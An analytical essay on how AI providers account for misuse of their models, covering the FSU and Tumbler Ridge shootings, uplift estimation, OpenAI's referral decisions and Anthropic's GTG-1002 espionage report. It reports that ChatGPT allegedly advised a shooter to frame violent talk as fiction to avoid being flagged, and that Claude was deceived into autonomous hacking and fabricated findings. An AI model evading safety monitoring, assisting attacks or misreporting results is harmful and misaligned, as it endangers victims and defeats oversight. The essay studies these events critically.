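OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. The statement appears in a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal also received it. Two days after the police briefing, a second article in Fortune (2025) pointed out that the public knew what he had asked but not how ChatGPT had answered. Readers therefore had to take OpenAI's word for both what ChatGPT had said and how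 much it mattered.

No provider appears to have commented publicly on its model's part in a biological or chemical attack in 2025 or 2026. The closest example is Anthropic's estimate that its model gave limited uplift to the avian influenza researcher, who may have meant no harm. The discussion of biology below therefore rests on reasoning and one laboratory trial, not on an actual attack.

### From "public" to "no difference"

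When a provider uses the public availability of information to show that its model didn't matter, the full argument runs roughly like this:

1. Everything the model told the attacker was public.
2. So the attacker would have found it without the model.
3. So the model made no difference to the harm.

In its statements on the two cases, OpenAI asserts only the first line. Most readers will assume the others, but each needs its own evidence.

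In the FSU case, the first line is mostly true. Gun manuals are online, and so are lists of past shootings. But no website had a comment on the photographs Ikner uploaded that morning, or on how much coverage three deaths at his own university would get. ChatGPT produced those answers by applying general facts to his situation. The answers were probably trivial. If so, that is why they didn't matter, and whether they were public has little to do with it.

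"Public" information includes the first result of a web search, but also a paragraph in an old specialist journal that a few hundred people have read and fewer have understood. Since models learn largely from published text, a provider could call the ingredients of almost any answer public. The claim that information was public is therefore weak evidence about uplift.

The second line of argument is about whether the attacker could have found the information himself. To find something by searching, he has to know roughly what to look for, recognise it when he sees it and keep going when the first attempts fail. Ikner would have had little trouble with any of this. He studied at FSU and could have guessed that the student union filled up at lunchtime. Someone who already owns a gun can find out how it works in a minute or two.

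Other people might give up, even when alternatives are close at hand. The clearest evidence comes from suicide. Kreitman's *The Coal Gas Story* (1976) showed that suicides in the United Kingdom fell during the 1960s as the gas supply to British homes became less poisonous. People knew of other methods, but too few switched to them to make up the difference. The effect may well be smaller for planned attacks, which are less impulsive than many suicides. Even so, the finding shows that we can't assume someone would have used another method just because he could have.

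Even if Ikner would eventually have found every fact without ChatGPT, he might have taken longer, made more mistakes or talked to someone who became worried. If he had put his 19 questions to a friend that morning, the friend might have called the police, but a search engine wouldn't have. Public availability therefore doesn't settle whether ChatGPT made a difference, because the answer also depends on whether ChatGPT is compared with a friend or a search engine.

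OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner, but the public availability of facts about guns doesn't support that denial. Their year of conversation included both suggestions that he seek help and detailed answers about massacres, and it might have made him more or less likely to attack.

OpenAI could make a better argument about at least one of the answers. Ikner's last question was about the shotgun, which failed. On the reported facts, that answer seems to have contributed nothing to the two deaths, and this would be true even if the information had not been public.

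### What a model can add to public facts

Tax law is public, but people still pay accountants because finding a rule is only a small part of what they need. An accountant also chooses which of several rules applies, combines it with others, notices the mistake in last year's return and adapts the advice to a client who moved in June.

An attacker may need the same help with finding, choosing and combining information. The public-information argument is strongest for finding, though even here a model can save weeks. Choosing is harder for a novice. If there are 20 published accounts of how to do something and most are wrong or out of date, a person who can't tell them apart may spend months on the bad ones. Combining sources is also difficult, because those written for different purposes leave out different things and assume different equipment.

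Correcting errors may be the most valuable kind of help. Textbooks may cover the general causes of rocket failure, but none describes the test that the cell in Yemen asked Claude about. A person with such a problem would normally need an expert willing to look at it. Adapting advice to what someone already has and knows is similar, because the facts about that person aren't public even if everything else is.

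The FSU messages contain small examples of ChatGPT correcting a possible error and offering to help the user choose. WLRN reports that ChatGPT warned that one kind of cartridge would be dangerous in a shotgun. It also asked what the ammunition was for and offered to recommend a suitable firearm or ammunition. Joshi's lawyers use this in their argument, describing ChatGPT as an active product that shapes conversations, according to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation, timing, and victim thresholds*.

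Writing about Las Vegas, Fortune accepted that Livelsberger could have got the information elsewhere, but argued that ChatGPT adds to the problem by making information easier to get and more conversational.

For a shooting, none of this help adds much, because a person with a loaded gun has few technical problems left to solve. A biological attack would involve many steps, and small improvements at each step compound. Suppose a novice has an 80 per cent chance of getting each of ten steps right. If the steps are independent and he can't retry, he completes all ten about 11 per cent of the time. If a model raises his chance at each step to 85 per cent using only public information, he completes all ten about 20 per cent of the time, which is nearly double.

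These numbers are invented, and a model could also have the opposite effect by giving confident but wrong advice at one step and ruining a project that would have worked. But the numbers still illustrate why the public-information argument should count for less after a biological attack than after a shooting.

### The best defence of OpenAI

The most complete defence of OpenAI in the FSU case is *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, an article by the journalist Brown in the magazine Reason. Brown goes beyond OpenAI's statement by also arguing for the second and third lines. She thinks a basic search would have given Ikner everything ChatGPT told him, and that it is "silly to imagine" he couldn't have carried out the shooting without ChatGPT's answers.

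She also argues that each question was innocent on its own. People ask how guns work because they hunt or are curious, and someone who fears school shootings might ask how the country would react to one. If ChatGPT refused all such questions, many harmless users would lose something useful, and a determined criminal would look elsewhere. If OpenAI reported everyone who asked them, the police would get too many useless leads, and some innocent people would have frightening or dangerous encounters with officers. Users might also move to foreign AI tools whose owners ignore American police requests.

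Brown is probably right that the facts Ikner obtained were publicly available, and it is hard to name one he needed ChatGPT for. Her suggestion that his questions may have been too scattered for anyone to connect is weaker. WLRN had reported a month earlier that he asked about guns, their safety systems and the student union's busiest hours within about two hours on the morning of the shooting. Brown also doubts that ChatGPT could remember his earlier conversations. According to CyberScoop, Joshi's complaint alleges that its records show it could, but no court has tested this yet.

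Those two points bear on whether OpenAI should have noticed Ikner, and they don't make ChatGPT's answers any more useful to him. The downsides of refusing and reporting are good reasons for a company to keep answering questions about guns, just as there are good reasons to keep selling kitchen knives. But a company can be right to answer such questions in general and still have contributed to a particular death by answering them.

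### Uplift as a probability of necessity

Brown and the plaintiffs disagree about what would have happened without ChatGPT. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a formal definition of the relevant quantity in 1999 and called it the probability of necessity. Applied here, it is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the model, given that the person did have the model and the harm did happen. In symbols:

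PN = P(no harm if the person had not had the model | the person had the model, and harm occurred)

Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody gets to see the same attack with and without the model. But Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed that success rates in comparable groups put limits on it. The lower limit is:

PN ≥ (success rate with the model − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the model

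Suppose that 12 per cent of people who try something succeed with the model, and 8 per cent succeed with a search engine alone. Of 100 people who have the model, 12 succeed. If the same 100 had only had a search engine, 8 would have succeeded. So at most 8 of the 12 would have succeeded anyway, and at least 4 of the 12, or 33 per cent, needed the model. The result would be the same even if all the information was publicly available.

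The true share could be higher than 33 per cent, because the model may also have spoiled some attempts. If it gave bad advice to 3 of the 8 people who would have succeeded by searching, and they failed, then only 5 of the 12 successes would have happened anyway. The other 7, or 58 per cent, needed the model. Tian and Pearl's upper limit is the failure rate without the model divided by the success rate with it. Here that is 92 ÷ 12, which is more than 1, so it doesn't exclude any share above 33 per cent. If the model never spoils an attempt, an assumption Pearl calls monotonicity, the true share is exactly the lower limit of 33 per cent.

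The idea of a doubled risk follows from the same formula. Most civil cases are decided by whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning its probability is above 50 per cent. The lower limit equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. It exceeds one half exactly when RR exceeds 2. If the success rate with search alone is 8 per cent, the model would have to raise it above 16 per cent, since a rate of 12 per cent gives a ratio of only 1.5.

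A provider might conclude from a ratio of 1.5 that its model was probably not necessary. That follows if the model never spoils an attempt. Otherwise a ratio below 2 leaves the matter open, as the 58 per cent example shows. (What courts do with such figures depends on their rules about causation, which vary.)

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the two groups are comparable. If people who choose a model are more determined than people who search, they would have done better anyway, and the difference between 12 and 8 overstates the model's effect. If they turn to the model because they are less able, the difference understates it. Random assignment solves this problem, so a trial is much more useful here than a set of misuse cases.

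The result also depends on what the person would have used otherwise. If a rival company's model would have given him an 11 per cent chance, the lower limit for the first company's model drops from 33 to about 8 per cent. If the rival's model is just as good, it drops to zero. Both companies could then truthfully say that their model made no difference, even though AI models had raised the success rate by half. A finding about uplift should therefore specify the alternative, and ideally give results for both a search engine and the best rival model.

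Whether the model was necessary also depends on how the harm is defined. If the man in the invented poisoning would have succeeded within a year anyway, the model wasn't necessary for him to kill a colleague eventually, but it may well have been necessary for her death that month. The formula captures a difference in timing or severity only if the definition of the harm includes the date or the number of victims.

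Finally, the result depends on where the calculation starts. OpenAI's statement about Ikner effectively starts on the morning of the shooting, when he already had guns and was asking questions. For an attempt at that stage, the chance of killing someone might be 90 per cent with ChatGPT and 88 per cent without it, which gives a lower limit of about 2 per cent. Joshi's complaint starts months earlier. If long conversations with a chatbot raised the chance that someone like Ikner would attack at all from one in a million to three in a million, the lower limit would be 67 per cent. If the chatbot's sympathy and referrals to crisis lines reduced that chance, the lower limit would be zero. All of these figures are made up, and no ethical trial could measure the effect of such conversations on the chance of an attack. But they show that OpenAI could be right about the morning of 17 April and still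 have left out most of the dispute.

### A laboratory trial with 153 people

One good experiment in biology tested whether AI models add anything to public information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models or only the internet, then had them attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Both groups could look up published information.

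In the AI group, four of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. Taken at face value, these results put the lower limit on the probability of necessity at zero, and a provider could fairly cite them as evidence that AI didn't turn novices into competent biologists.

But the trial was too small to provide much evidence about such a rare outcome. By a rough calculation, if AI doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would still fail to find a significant difference about seven times in ten, using the usual statistical standard. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with an effect large enough to satisfy the more-likely-than-not test.

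The researchers also compared success at individual tasks, which more people completed. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The formula then gives a lower limit of about 29 per cent at the central estimate, zero at the bottom of the interval and 62 per cent at the top. The results are consistent with a model that hinders people and with one that would have been necessary for most of the successes at a task. The central estimate suggests modest help, which is a reasonable best guess for the models the participants used.

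Those models date from mid-2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. A provider that cited this trial after an attack involving a 2026 model would be relying on evidence about a different product. No one seems to have published a comparable randomised trial with 2026 models.

Even a large trial with current models would give an average, which can hide big differences between people. Suppose that half of all novices can't fix their own mistakes, and succeed 2 per cent of the time with search and 10 per cent with the model. The other half succeed 14 per cent of the time either way. The averages are 8 and 12 per cent, as before, and the lower limit is again 33 per cent. But the lower limit is 80 per cent for someone in the first half and zero for someone in the second.

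An investigator studying one attacker would therefore have to find out which half he resembled. His training, his notes and any failed attempts before he opened the chatbot would help, as would replaying his prompts on the same version of the model. Knowing whether the facts were on the internet wouldn't help, because both halves in this example had the same internet access.

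## Does it matter whom the company's investigators answer to?

OpenAI says it found Phoenix Ikner's account only after the shooting in Florida. It found the account of another school shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, eight months before she killed anyone, and its staff argued about whether to call the police. Her case is therefore mostly a dispute about OpenAI's own conduct, and OpenAI was among the first to judge it.

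### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged her, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI closed her account and didn't tell the police.

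She then used a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), whose reporter has read parts of her chat history, describes how ChatGPT soon advised her to present violent talk as fiction to avoid being flagged again. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother at home, five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

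The public learned about the first account 11 days later, when The Wall Street Journal reported on it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's safety team and said there had "of course" been a failure (Taylor, 2026, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*). On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed the second account in a letter to Solomon. She wrote that OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but had discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

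Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in California that month. They chose California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). Thirty students, teachers and other witnesses also filed suits on 2 September. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province and the school district have sued too, and by November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 suits over the shooting.

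### What is established and what is disputed

OpenAI accepts that its system flagged the account, that people reviewed it, and that the company considered telling the police and decided not to. The parties disagree about who wanted what, who decided, and why.

The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Cia Edmonds, whose daughter survived being shot, has said that 12 employees wanted to contact them. That number probably comes from the dozen who debated the question, and press accounts suggest that only some of them were in favour.

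In April, the plaintiffs argued that OpenAI avoided a referral because it would have set a precedent, forcing the company to report so many users that the public would see ChatGPT as dangerous (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*). The September complaints allege that the investigators were overruled by Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose team handles public relations and policy, or by someone under him, and that Altman approved the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes one complaint as making this claim "on information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use when they believe something but can't yet prove it from their own knowledge.

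Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false to say Chris Lehane was involved with our original referral decision". He also said that the investigators don't report to Lehane "in any way" and that public relations played no part. His denial is specific enough that emails and organisation charts could disprove it if it is untrue. But in his published remarks, Kwon doesn't say whether the investigators recommended a referral or who made the decision.

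No court has ruled on any of this. In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It has also asked to move the cases to British Columbia, and the judge was due to hear that request on 17 December.

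In the most recent ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the logs sealed, allowing only narrow redactions such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation, among other reasons. Corley noted that the police hadn't asked for sealing and that the province opposed it, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The court was to release the documents on 8 December.

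### Judging one's own decision

To judge its decision not to call the police, OpenAI has to ask whether its staff acted well in June 2025, given the information they had then. This doesn't require an estimate of uplift, a toxicologist or a laboratory trial. But OpenAI does have to set aside what it has learned since, and it is judging its own staff.

O'Leary said that, based on what OpenAI could see in June, the company had found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold, but that it would refer the same account to the police under its newer criteria. These statements are consistent if the staff applied the old rule correctly and the rule was too narrow. That explanation also suits OpenAI, because it places the fault in a rule the company has already replaced.

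The conclusion may still be right, but two facts make it less certain. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, Mother Jones reported in September that OpenAI had banned the first account for discussing an attack on a famous, real shopping mall. If so, the conversations included a target, although that doesn't show an attack was imminent.

The second is when the new criteria took effect. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining them with outside experts "several months" before her letter. If they were in force before 10 February, someone could have reread the recent bans under them and referred Van Rootselaar in time. By O'Leary's own description of the criteria, such a review would have led to a referral, but she doesn't mention whether anyone did one.

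### Hindsight in both directions

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias makes OpenAI's decision look worse than it may have been. Eby said "it seems they could have prevented this", and the families' Canadian lawyer, John Rice, called the attack "specific, predictable, and preventable".

As an invented example, suppose that 2,000 accounts a year look as alarming as Van Rootselaar's did in June, and that two of the users go on to kill eight people each. The reviewer in June would then have been looking at an account with a 1 in 1,000 chance that its owner would kill. She could have called all 2,000 users harmless and been right 99.9 per cent of the time. After the attack, everyone is looking only at the killer's account, and it seems obvious that OpenAI should have reported it.

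But being right that often doesn't make silence the correct policy. If a police visit would prevent one attack in four, referring all 2,000 users would save four lives a year on average, or one life for every 500 referrals. Some people would accept that, and others would say it puts too many innocent people in front of armed officers. The choice depends on the whole group of similar accounts, not on Tumbler Ridge alone. OpenAI typically refers only 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

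Hindsight can also bias a judgment in the company's favor. Nobody knew in June whether she would attack in eight days or eight months, but the eight-month gap between the ban and the attack can make the reviewers seem right that the danger wasn't imminent. Someone who knows how the attack happened can also point to warnings she never gave. OpenAI told the court that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Mother Jones reports that she discussed schools with ChatGPT as possible targets, which can also be true if she never named her own.

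The company also learns much less from cases that end without harm. If a reviewer ignores a serious threat and the user happens to lose interest in carrying it out, nobody reopens the file, and the company counts the decision as a good one.

Hindsight can't have influenced anything an employee wrote in June 2025, before the attack. If two reviewers recommended calling the police then, OpenAI can't dismiss their recommendation as hindsight. But it should count for less if they wanted to refer 300 other users that year than if they wanted to refer three. OpenAI should have the actual number, and the September plaintiffs are seeking all its internal documents on the decision (Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

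Some of the evidence that now makes the attack look predictable didn't exist in June. In October 2026, the FBI arrested James Cody Bryant, who allegedly gave Van Rootselaar advice and money in the six months before the shooting and talked with her daily on Discord, a messaging platform. Bryant has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI's reviewers couldn't have seen those conversations in June because they hadn't happened yet, and OpenAI doesn't run Discord. OpenAI separately failed to find the second account, which was on its own service.

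British Columbia also has an interest in the verdict. Van Rootselaar had been in a psychiatric hospital, and OpenAI argues that the case involves the province's police, mental-health care, firearms regulation and schools. If a court finds that one call from OpenAI would have prevented the deaths, which nobody has shown, people may ask fewer questions about those institutions.

### What a provider could change internally

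The obvious remedy for the problem alleged in the September suits is to have investigators report to someone with no responsibility for policy, communications or sales, rather than to executives who manage the company's image. This would prevent the kind of veto that the plaintiffs describe and make it easier for investigators to report bad news to senior management.

If Kwon is right, OpenAI already keeps its investigators separate from Lehane's team. But Kwon also told NPR that the investigators and the legal department both report to him. Legal departments protect companies from liability, so an executive who runs both teams has to weigh a candid finding against the risk that it could help a lawsuit against the company. Involving lawyers can also make an internal report privileged, which lets the company withhold it from outsiders. Inshorts reports that the legal team argued for users'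 privacy when other staff wanted to alert the police more often. Privacy is a good reason for restraint, but that restraint also keeps the number of referrals low.

When Kwon defended the referral decision in September, he was also vouching for teams that he runs. Even if nobody from public relations was involved in the original decision, the company's judgement on it wasn't independent of the people who made it. A provider could reduce this problem by giving the later review to staff who had no part in the decision and don't answer to anyone who did, but they would still work for the same company and might own shares in it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, makes this objection to all self-regulation by AI companies. He left before the Tumbler Ridge decision and is a harsh critic of OpenAI, but the objection doesn't depend on inside knowledge.

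Written referral criteria, fixed in advance, also help. If there is a dated copy of the rule in force in June 2025, a later reader can check whether staff followed it, and the company can't quietly describe it as stricter or looser than it was. The rule itself can still be bad, and by OpenAI's own account that is what went wrong here. OpenAI's current, more flexible criteria should catch more people like Van Rootselaar, but they also leave more to the reviewer's judgement, so it will be harder to show afterwards that a particular decision broke the rule.

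The most direct remedy for hindsight is to have the file reviewed by people who don't know the outcome. After an attack, the provider could take the file as it stood on the day of the decision, mix it with 19 others that staff closed in the same month, and ask several trained people which they would refer. If they pick the attacker's file and two others, the original decision looks poor. If they pick it along with 14 others, the reviewer probably did what the threshold required, and the threshold is the problem. If they leave it out, the company has a much better defence than its own assurance that the decision was reasonable.

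This would be hard to do for Tumbler Ridge, because most trained reviewers would recognise the case. It would work better as a routine. Each month, a second reader could review a sample of the cases that the first reader decided not to refer, before anyone knows how they end. The company would then learn of any disagreement while the user was still alive and the police could still visit. However, the second reader would see only what is in the file, and so would also have missed the second account.

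A committee of the board outranks the executives and could see patterns across cases, such as how often executives reject a recommendation to call the police, and whether they do so more often when a referral would be embarrassing. But directors usually meet only a few times a year and rely on papers that management prepares, so they would struggle to stop a decision made in an afternoon. They also have a duty to the company, whose interests are the source of the conflict.

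Finally, a provider can protect employees who disagree. At a minimum, a reviewer who recommends a referral and is overruled should be able to put her reasons in the file and send them to someone outside her chain of command, without risking her job. A stronger protection would require the executive who overrules her to sign a written explanation. This would discourage casual refusals and leave the kind of evidence that is missing from the public dispute about Lehane. It might also lead executives to approve weak referrals to avoid signing anything, with the harm to innocent users that Brown described in the Florida case. These protections would help dissenting employees get heard, but those employees could still be wrong.

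OpenAI published an outline of its referral process in April 2026, the day before the first California suits. The outline mentions "structured criteria" for assessing risk but doesn't include them, beyond the general test of imminent and credible harm. OpenAI has a reason to withhold some of them, since a user like Van Rootselaar could study them to avoid a referral. Experts in mental health and behaviour advise on difficult cases, which provides a second opinion, but not from someone comparing the case blindly with others. The outline doesn't mention reporting lines, review by the board or protection for staff who disagree. OpenAI may have such arrangements, but the public knows about its reporting lines only from Kwon's reply to a lawsuit, and about the debate in June because people familiar with it spoke to a newspaper.

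## Do providers overstate the attacks they have stopped?

After the shootings in Florida and British Columbia, OpenAI had reasons to make ChatGPT's part look small. A provider that has stopped an attack gains more by making the attack look serious. The most disputed example is a spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and described in a 13-page report that November. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", its label for people who misuse AI.)

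### What Anthropic claimed about GTG-1002

According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them. The hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, and told it they were security staff doing defensive tests. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical" work by itself, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention.

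Anthropic based the percentage on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At the peak, several arrived each second, which shows that software was sending them. But the speed doesn't show what share of the work Claude did, because that depends on what counts as work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, the human share was between 1 and 14 per cent.

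The human share of the work would be larger if it were measured by difficulty. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework that fed tasks to Claude, and that people had built it (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). The figure for "tactical" work seems to leave out building the framework.

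The claim had also become broader by December. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that the attackers had automated 80 to 90 per cent of "the work that previously required humans to do" (House Homeland Security Committee, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, hearing record, 2026).

Graham also said Anthropic had "high confidence" in its finding about China, for three reasons. The hackers had hidden behind a sophisticated network, their targets matched those the Chinese state was known to pursue, and they kept Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks and national holidays. Office hours are weak evidence, since many people share that time zone and anyone can imitate a timetable. Klein cited stronger evidence, an overlap with infrastructure used by earlier Chinese state hackers, but outsiders haven't seen it. He said there was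 further evidence that he couldn't disclose.

Anthropic also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including login details that didn't work. Anthropic describes this as an obstacle for the attackers, who had to check everything. Investigators have the same problem, because Claude may have logged a successful break-in that never happened. Anthropic says it "validated" the successful intrusions but doesn't explain how, and it used Claude extensively in its own analysis.

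### The criticisms and Anthropic's replies

Many security researchers wanted evidence they could use. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are the addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that let organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. The Stack collected similar complaints, including one from a specialist known as djnn, who asked how a security team was supposed to recognise an AI agent in its network.

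Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to companies and research labs with which it has sharing agreements, but didn't want to make them public. Anthropic has a decent reason for this, since attackers can also learn from public indicators what to change. But other firms do publish them. Five weeks earlier, the security company Volexity had released a report on a different group with suspected links to China. Volexity included indicators and concluded with high confidence that the group was using language models.

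Indicators could have shown a company that GTG-1002 had been in its network, but they wouldn't have settled the argument over whether Claude or a person had done most of the work. To judge that, outsiders would need the kind of detail that Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked for: prompts, code samples, failures, and how often people had to step in.

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agrees that the tools were mostly open-source, and Graham testified that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. But the company argues that Claude added speed and scale. Klein estimated that without Claude, the work would have taken a team of about ten people.

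However, Anthropic hasn't said what tools it assumes those ten people would use. If one skilled hacker with ordinary scripts could already do the work of four, Claude would have multiplied that hacker's output by two and a half, not ten. That is a large increase, but Easterly was right that readers couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools would have handled as well.

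Graham acknowledged that most of the break-in attempts failed. If "a handful" means four or five, the hackers got into about one in seven of their targets. It is hard to say whether this is poor, because nobody has published a comparable figure for a human team attacking the same organisations. A few successes can also be enough in espionage, and Anthropic says the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. The low success rate is more a reason to avoid exaggerating Claude's skill than to dismiss the campaign.

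Other critics thought the report was advertising. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. A security consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic did draw conclusions that suited it. It advised security teams to experiment with AI for defence, which it sells, and Graham asked Congress to keep advanced chips away from Chinese competitors.

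But LeCun had his own interests, since Meta was known for releasing open models. An advertisement would also normally leave out that the product made up data and that a false story helped hackers get past its safeguards. The commercial benefit is a good reason to ask Anthropic for evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular claim is wrong.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a more specific doubt. She found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model, whose owner was likely to notice them, when they could have built something of their own. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. They may instead have wanted the best tool, and Anthropic's later cases make the choice look less strange. In 2026 the company caught a Chinese defence researcher with apparent links to the army using Claude, and it accused seven Chinese AI companies of covertly copying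 its models.

### Has anyone confirmed the campaign?

No government, victim or other security firm appears to have published independent evidence that confirms or contradicts Anthropic's account. The Express Tribune reported analysts' warnings that the company hadn't released the information needed to verify the link to China.

Several organisations have repeated the account, which can look like confirmation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) said in its letter inviting Anthropic to testify that it had taken its facts from the company's report. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks, but he treated the attack itself as established. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hackers' techniques, lists more than 20 techniques in its entry on the campaign. The entry cites only Anthropic's report for each one, and its wording closely follows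 Anthropic's.

Some later accounts are more cautious than Anthropic's original account. MITRE writes of a "likely China nexus", and the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". Anthropic itself referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" in September 2026, although this may just be looser wording.

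Others have claimed more than Anthropic did. CyberScoop's article opened by saying that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but 30 was the number of targets. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* refers to about 30 US targets, whereas Graham's testimony refers to foreign governments and global companies.

The lack of confirmation isn't strong evidence against Anthropic. Victims of espionage rarely announce it, and governments may know more than they publish. An attack of this kind was also feasible at the time. CyberScoop notes that New York University researchers had built a similar framework earlier in 2025 and used it to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

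The campaign probably took place, and Claude probably did much of the routine work. The public has only Anthropic's word for the percentage and the Chinese sponsor. The clearest overstatement is the phrase "largely without human intervention", because people built the framework, chose the targets and approved each move from scouting to break-in to theft.

### What "disrupted" leaves open

Anthropic says the bans in its "disrupted" weapons cases "shut down the whole operation". One of those cases involved the rocket-building cell in Yemen, but Anthropic also reports that the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline, without Claude. The bans ended the cell's use of the accounts Anthropic had found and may have slowed its work, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't show that they shut down the rocket programme.

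GTG-1002 had time to do damage before Anthropic acted. It took Anthropic up to two weeks from the first confirmed attacks to detect the group and another ten days to ban accounts, so some may have stayed open for more than three weeks. There were signs that the hackers had given other teams lasting access to victims' networks. Closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a network. The victims would have had to do that themselves, and the public doesn't know whether they did.

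People a provider bans can often go elsewhere. The Chinese defence researcher was already running another model on an internal network. The operator of the platform for virologists returned within days of his ban and was soon developing the platform through new consumer subscriptions. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it links to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

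A provider can also choose what to count. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for a drone swarm, but the freelancers had used eight of them only for ordinary work. Anthropic could report this as one operation, nine accounts or one account used for weapons. Conversely, the reseller's account behind the orthopoxvirus application served many customers.

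Whatever unit a provider uses, its count leaves out everyone the provider missed. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse has the same limit. It covers only hackers whom Anthropic caught, who may be less careful than the rest. Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, where readers may take them to describe hackers who use AI in general.

### Why a rising count of bans is ambiguous

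Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts for misuse in one year and 2,000 in the next. It announces that its detection has improved, and a critic replies that misuse is out of control. The table shows what might have happened, using invented figures that a real provider wouldn't have.

| | Accounts misusing the model | Share caught | Banned | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
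| Second year, if detection doubled | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Second year, if misuse doubled | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Second year, if misuse quadrupled and detection got worse | 40,000 | 5% | 2,000 | 38,000 |

The public sees only the column of bans, which is the same in all three versions of the second year. The count could also double if the same people opened twice as many accounts, or if the provider banned more innocent users.

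To tell these versions apart, someone has to measure the share of misusing accounts that the provider catches. Outside testers could open 100 accounts, imitate known kinds of misuse without telling the investigators, and see how many the provider bans. If it bans 20, it probably catches between 13 and 29 per cent of such accounts. With 2,000 bans, the total would then be between about 7,000 and 15,000 accounts, which fits the version in which detection improved and rules out the two in which misuse grew. However, the estimate depends on how closely the testers imitate real misuse, and they may be easier to catch than a foreign intelligence service.

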